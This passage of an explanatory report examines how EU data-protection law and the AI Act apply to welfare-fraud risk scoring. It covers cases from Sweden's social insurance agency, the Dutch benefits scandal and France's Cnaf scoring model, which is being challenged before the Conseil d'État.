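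It is less clear whether being picked for a check affects someone as seriously as being refused a loan. A letter asking for one payslip probably does not, but a check that delays the rent money probably does. The ruling also does not ban scores that count as decisions, because Article 22 allows an automated decision if a national law authorises it and protects the people concerned. A government that lost in court could pass such a law and keep using its scores.

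### What the AI Act adds

Since February 2025 the AI Act has banned some kinds of social scoring. *Remissvar över betänkandet Ett datalyft mot fel, fusk och frånvaro* (2026), a comment on a proposed law by Sweden's human rights institute (Institutet för mänskliga rättigheter), sets out the conditions. The ban covers AI that evaluates people over a period of time by their social behaviour or personal characteristics, if the score leads to harmful treatment that is unjustified or disproportionate, or that happens in a context unrelated to the one the data came from.

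Most fraud models would probably escape the ban, because an agency that uses housing benefit records to check housing benefit claims is not taking data out of context. The European Commission's guidelines give one welfare example of a banned practice, in which an agency predicts fraud from facts with no apparent connection to it, such as the nationality of a claimant's spouse. The Dutch risk model's use of citizenship comes close to that, although the ministry could have replied that citizenship is relevant because foreigners need a residence permit to get the benefit.

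The EU AI Act protects claimants mainly through its list of high-risk uses, which includes AI that public authorities use to judge whether people are eligible for essential benefits, or to grant, reduce, withdraw or reclaim those benefits. Developers of such systems must manage risks, check the quality of the training data and keep records. Agencies must assign competent staff to oversee the system, and must tell people that it plays a part in decisions about them.

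Public bodies must also assess a system's effects on fundamental rights before they first use it. They have to describe who is likely to be affected, what harm could result, how staff will oversee the system, and what the agency will do if something goes wrong, including how people can complain. They must send the results to the supervisor and register their use of the system in a public EU database.

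Dutch MPs asked their own government, without success, for two of the Act's measures, a compulsory register and notice to individuals. The Act's assessment is weaker. As with the Dutch human rights assessment, nobody has to approve it, and the Swedish institute wanted penalties for agencies that skip it. The Act also lets each country decide whether its own public bodies can be fined.

### Where a risk score could slip through

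A system on the AI Act's high-risk list can be exempt if it does only a narrow procedural task or prepares for a human assessment. The Act does not allow this exemption for systems that profile people. A fraud score almost certainly does, so an agency should not be able to claim the exemption by arguing that the score only helps staff choose files. The exemption should still cover a program that only sorts incoming documents.

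Developers first judge for themselves, though, whether they qualify for the exemption from the high-risk rules. They have to document their reasons, and the Act as adopted in 2024 still requires them to register the system, so a supervisor who looked could find the doubtful cases. The Dutch government classes very few of its algorithms as high-risk, which suggests there would be many such cases.

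The wording of the list leaves more room for argument. An agency could argue that the official who carries out the check, rather than its model, judges eligibility. The Swedish institute writes only that systems for selecting claimants may count as high-risk. Child protection fits the wording even less well. Gladsaxe's model would have picked out families to be offered help, without granting or withdrawing any benefit.

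The Act also applies only to systems that infer from data how to produce their output. Its preamble excludes those that only carry out rules written by people, such as the points and thresholds that Dutch agencies used. Some trained models may also fall outside the Act, since the Commission's guidelines exclude some uses of logistic regression, a long-established statistical method. The GDPR has no such limit, so it remains the main EU protection against harm from simple tools such as spreadsheets.

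Only the authorities will be able to read the section of the database that covers systems for law enforcement, migration and border control. This does not affect ordinary benefit checks, but the distinction between those checks and law enforcement may become less clear. The Swedish government has proposed a crime-fighting unit within the social insurance agency, and the data protection authority, IMY, supported the accompanying privacy rules in *Yttrande över En brottsbekämpande verksamhet hos Försäkringskassan*. If that unit scored claimants, the agency might argue that the scoring system's entry belonged in the closed section.

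### The delay

The high-risk duties were due to start on 2 August 2026, but an amendment known as the Digital Omnibus came into force six days earlier and postponed them.

| Rule | Applies from |
|---|---|
| GDPR limit on solely automated decisions | May 2018 |
| Ban on certain social scoring | February 2025 |
| Duties for new high-risk systems in areas such as benefits | 2 December 2027, instead of August 2026 |
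| Duties for high-risk AI in regulated products, such as machinery | 2 August 2028, instead of August 2027 |
| Duties for public authorities' high-risk systems already in use | 2 August 2030, or earlier if the design changes significantly |

The last row matters most to claimants. An agency that starts using a model in November 2027 could have almost three years before the duties apply to it, while one that starts in December would have to comply immediately. The transition is meant to give authorities time to adapt systems already in use, but it also benefits those that launch early and then change little.

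Until then, claimants can rely on the ban on social scoring, the GDPR, and national and European laws against discrimination. A court can stop a harmful system under any of these, but none of them requires an agency to list the system in the EU database, so claimants first have to find out about it some other way.

### How much did the Dutch affair shape the Act?

The dates suggest that public backlash had less influence on the listing of benefit systems than one might expect. The European Commission set out its plan to regulate high-risk AI in a white paper in February 2020, two weeks after the SyRI judgment and before the childcare affair was well known outside the Netherlands. It published its proposal for the AI Act in April 2021, three months after the Dutch cabinet resigned. That proposal already banned social scoring by public authorities and listed benefit systems as high-risk.

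The 2021 proposal for the AI Act did not require agencies that use a system to assess its effects on fundamental rights. In June 2022 members of the European Parliament formally asked the Commission about the Dutch scandal, institutional racism and algorithms, and a year later parliament added the assessment to its version of the law. The final text kept a narrower form of the duty, mainly for public bodies. This sequence makes it likely that the scandal helped, but campaigners were also pressing for the duty with examples from many countries.

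The AI Act does not address the practice that did most of the damage to Dutch families, which was demanding back a year's benefit over one missed payment. An agency could still do this after registering its model, assessing it and telling every parent about it.

### Sweden: withdrawn before a ruling

Försäkringskassan, the Swedish Social Insurance Agency, pays parents who stay home from work to look after a sick child. From 2013 it used machine learning to give applicants for this benefit a risk score, and a high enough score automatically led to an investigation, according to Computer Weekly's *Swedish welfare authority suspends ‘discriminatory’ AI model*. Payments could stop during the investigation.

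Lighthouse Reports (2024) and the newspaper *Svenska Dagbladet* spent three years asking the agency for documents. It refused almost every request, even for figures it had already published in its annual reports. The journalists instead obtained data that the agency had once given to the social insurance inspectorate, ISF, for a report. The dataset covered more than 6,000 people whom the algorithm had flagged in 2017.

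The analysis found that the model selected too many women, migrants, people on low incomes and people without a university education. Members of these groups who had done nothing wrong were also more likely to come under suspicion. The data were seven years old by then, so the model may have changed, but the agency could have addressed this by releasing newer figures. The agency had already received several warnings.

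| Year | Who raised the problem | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | A committee on privacy, which described the practice as "citizen profiling" | The agency kept profiling applicants |
| 2018 | ISF, which found that the algorithm did not treat applicants equally | The agency rejected the analysis |
| 2020 | The agency's own data protection officer, who saw no legal basis for profiling | The agency kept the model |
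| 2024 | The press | The data protection authority opened an inquiry seven months later |

The official in charge of the algorithm told the journalists that being investigated was no disadvantage, since a human always made the final decision. The SCHUFA ruling weakened that argument. If a high score triggered an investigation without any human judgment, and the investigation left parents without money, there was a strong case that the score was itself an automated decision. A Swedish regulator or court could have settled the question.

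IMY, the Swedish data protection authority, opened its inquiry in June 2025. In its letter, *Tillsyn enligt dataskyddsförordningen* (2025), IMY cited the press investigation, asked how the agency selected parents for checks, and listed a reprimand, an order to change practices and a fine as possible outcomes. It also asked the agency to base its answers on current conditions. The agency replied on 5 September that it had stopped using the model a little over a month earlier and had no plans to bring it back.

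IMY closed the case that November. It explained in one paragraph of *Beslut efter tillsyn enligt dataskyddsförordningen* (2025) that the processing it had meant to examine had ended, so there was no reason to investigate further. It did not decide whether twelve years of scoring had been legal, and it ordered nothing for the parents the model had wrongly flagged.

The Swedish regulator could have continued its case after the model was switched off, as the Dutch regulator did when it fined the tax authority after the benefits service had stopped using its model. A regulator with many other cases may sensibly prefer those where harm is continuing, but closing the Swedish case shows other agencies that they can avoid a ruling by switching off a model once the regulator starts asking questions.

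The AI Act may deserve some credit for the withdrawal. A spokesperson told Computer Weekly that the agency had stopped using the profile in order to assess its compliance with the Act, whose requirements for high-risk systems were still a year from taking effect. But the inquiry was also under way, and the agency was starting to receive absence data from employers, which gave it a more direct way to check whether parents who claimed to have been at home had been at work.

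### What Sweden uses instead

The agency introduced a new risk profile for sick pay in October 2025, about two months after it shelved the model. According to Försäkringskassan's *Redovisning av plan för genomförande av uppdrag att förebygga felaktiga utbetalningar* (2026), a set of rules picks out cases where someone may have worked while receiving sick pay. The agency then asks the tax authority whether an employer reported paying that person for the same period, compares the answer with the income on which their sick pay is based, and reviews the cases most worth investigating.

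This is better designed than a score based on who people are, since it ends with evidence about what they did. The agency itself notes that a match does not prove an error. For instance, someone on half-time sick leave who works the other half will have wages and benefits in the same month. But the details of the rules that select cases are secret, and because people wrote those rules, the profile may well fall outside the AI Act.

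The government ordered the agency to evaluate the profile and consider developing more profiles, with a final report due on 2 November 2026. The evaluation plan includes counting how many reviews find no error, which many agencies never do. It does not mention comparing men with women or migrants with others, the comparison that exposed problems in the old model.

Försäkringskassan also uses selection profiles for other benefits. According to its *Rätt från början och en återbetalningsverksamhet i balans* (2026), it uses one to find people on long-term sickness benefit who work more than the rules allow. Another helps staff decide which reviews of carers' benefits need less work, which could spare families some paperwork.

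The June report also contains evidence for a simpler approach. Since 2024 the agency has run campaigns telling the public that it is checking parents' claims for sick children more closely, and it reports that the share of claims with errors has fallen. It is hard to tell how much of the fall was due to the campaigns, but they warn everyone without singling out particular claimants.

An official inquiry has proposed a clearer legal basis for analysing personal data to select people for checks. In *Ett datalyft mot fel, fusk och frånvaro* (2026), Försäkringskassan supports an explicit rule but disagrees with part of the drafting. Its data protection officer had raised the lack of a legal basis six years earlier. Statskontoret, the Swedish Agency for Public Management, backs every proposal in the inquiry in its own *Ett datalyft mot fel, fusk och frånvaro* (2026).

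The human rights institute opposes the part of the proposal on data analysis and selection. It accepts that data can help the right people get the right benefits, but it found no proper analysis of discrimination, of the AI Act's assessment or of the ban on social scoring. It was surprised that the inquiry had ignored earlier experience with such models, including the agency's own. The proposal would keep methods, models and risk indicators secret whenever disclosure could harm the checks, which would make it even harder for journalists to repeat their investigation.

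### France: a case that outlived the model

France's family benefits system pays 13.8 million households (about 32 million people) through 101 local funds. The national fund, Cnaf, supplies the local funds with a model that scores and ranks households, and inspectors use the ranking to choose whom to check. In October 2024, 15 organisations, including La Quadrature du Net and Amnesty International France, asked the Conseil d'État, the highest administrative court, to end the model's use. Ten more joined in January 2026, according to Syndicat des avocats de France's *Algorithme discriminatoire de notation de la CNAF* (2026).

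That same month Cnaf replaced the 2018 version of the model and published the source code of its successor. Cnaf's *Transparence et garanties éthiques autour de l'algorithme d'appui aux contrôles des CAF* (2026) explains that the new model looks for households likely to have been overpaid by more than €600 over six months. It combines 17 indicators for the period before the state began pre-filling claimants' income declarations with 11 for the period since. The indicators include income, the amount of benefit received, whether the claimant's partner works, and whether a child over 19 lives at home.

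Cnaf left out nationality, gender, address, earlier checks and how often people log in to their account. It also set up an ethics committee with representatives of claimants. These are improvements, and outsiders can now see each indicator's weight, which Dutch and Swedish claimants never could while those countries' models were running.

The model is a logistic regression, which adds up the weights of the facts that apply to a household and converts the total into a probability. Each weight corresponds to an odds ratio, the number by which a fact multiplies the odds of an overpayment. If a household starts with a 5% risk, its odds are 1 to 19. A fact with an odds ratio of 2 makes the odds 2 to 19, a risk of about 9.5%. A second such fact makes them 4 to 19, or about 17%. A fact that somebody cannot easily change, such as having a partner without a job, can move the household far up the list.

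In 2024, the model triggered about 160,000 of the 2.5 million checks in which an inspector asked for documents or met the claimant, or 6.5%. Cnaf correctly stresses that the model triggers less than 1% of all its checks, but most of the 31.5 million checks that year were automatic comparisons of records that claimants never noticed. If the model selected no household twice, roughly one household in 85 was asked for documents or met an inspector because of it that year.

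### The arguments before the Conseil d'État

Both sides have to address the SCHUFA ruling. Cnaf argues that its score is not a decision, because inspectors do not see it and choose for themselves whom to check. The campaigners reply that inspectors receive lists sorted by score. They quote minutes of Cnaf's ethics committee, which record that inspectors check almost all the files in the top 1%.

La Quadrature du Net and its allies add that if the score had no significant effect on checks, it would be useless, and Cnaf could not justify processing so much personal data for it. This argument is incomplete because Article 22 concerns the effect on the person, and a score can strongly affect who gets checked without each check greatly affecting them. The campaigners' case is stronger if they can show how a check affects a household's income and daily life. France's rights ombudsman, the Défenseur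 des droits, has also questioned how meaningful human involvement is in decisions that are officially only partly automated.

The best evidence on discrimination comes from Cnaf itself. Its statisticians compared all claimants in 2024 with the 5% who had the highest scores, under both the old model and the new one. People on income support, housing benefit, the allowance for single parents and the allowance for disabled children were over-represented in the top 5%. Cnaf had given the study to its ethics committee, which includes members of some of the organisations suing Cnaf. Cnaf now disputes that the study is reliable enough to prove discrimination.

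Cnaf's broader defence is that targeting overpayments will always lead to poorer households, and that any other method, such as random checks or checks on the largest payments, would also weigh more on some people than on others. This is a fair point about large payments, since the Dutch "high benefit, high risk" rule also fell mostly on the poor. But random checks give every household the same chance of a visit. French law also treats economic vulnerability as a protected ground, so it was risky for Cnaf to say that poor people score higher "by construction".

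The campaigners also claim direct discrimination, because some indicators that raise the score reflect protected characteristics. Cnaf answers that it needs the same facts to calculate payments. That is a reason to hold the information, but not to count it against someone when inspectors choose whom to check.

The French case continued after Cnaf replaced the model. The campaigners are challenging Cnaf's refusal in September 2024 to abandon the scoring, when the 2018 version was in use, and they have asked the judges to rule on the new version if they reject the main claim. In Sweden, the regulator stopped asking questions as soon as the old model was gone. The difference is partly procedural, but it also matters that the questions in France came from campaigners, who had no reason to stop, rather than from the regulator.

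The campaigners want the Conseil d'État to refer the case to the EU's Court of Justice, whose answer would apply in every member state. Solidaires (2026), a French trade union federation that supports the case, expected a hearing in spring 2026, but no judgment seems to have appeared by early December. If the campaigners win on Article 22, France would need a law that authorises the score and protects claimants. If they win on discrimination, Cnaf would have to change the indicators or the way it uses them.

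Cnaf reported in April that the local funds had detected €508.8 million of fraud in 2025, up from €449.2 million the year before. That figure covers all kinds of checks and predates the new model, so it can't be used to judge whether scoring works better than the alternatives. Under the GDPR, Cnaf must be able to show that its processing of personal data is necessary.

Some checks begin with a police request instead of a score. La Quadrature du Net revealed in 2025 that local funds were checking claimants for this reason, and on 12 November 2026 it announced another lawsuit, over agreements that let the police and the benefits system exchange information (La Quadrature du Net, 2026). The AI Act does not cover such requests, so any protection for those claimants has to come from data protection law and the French courts.
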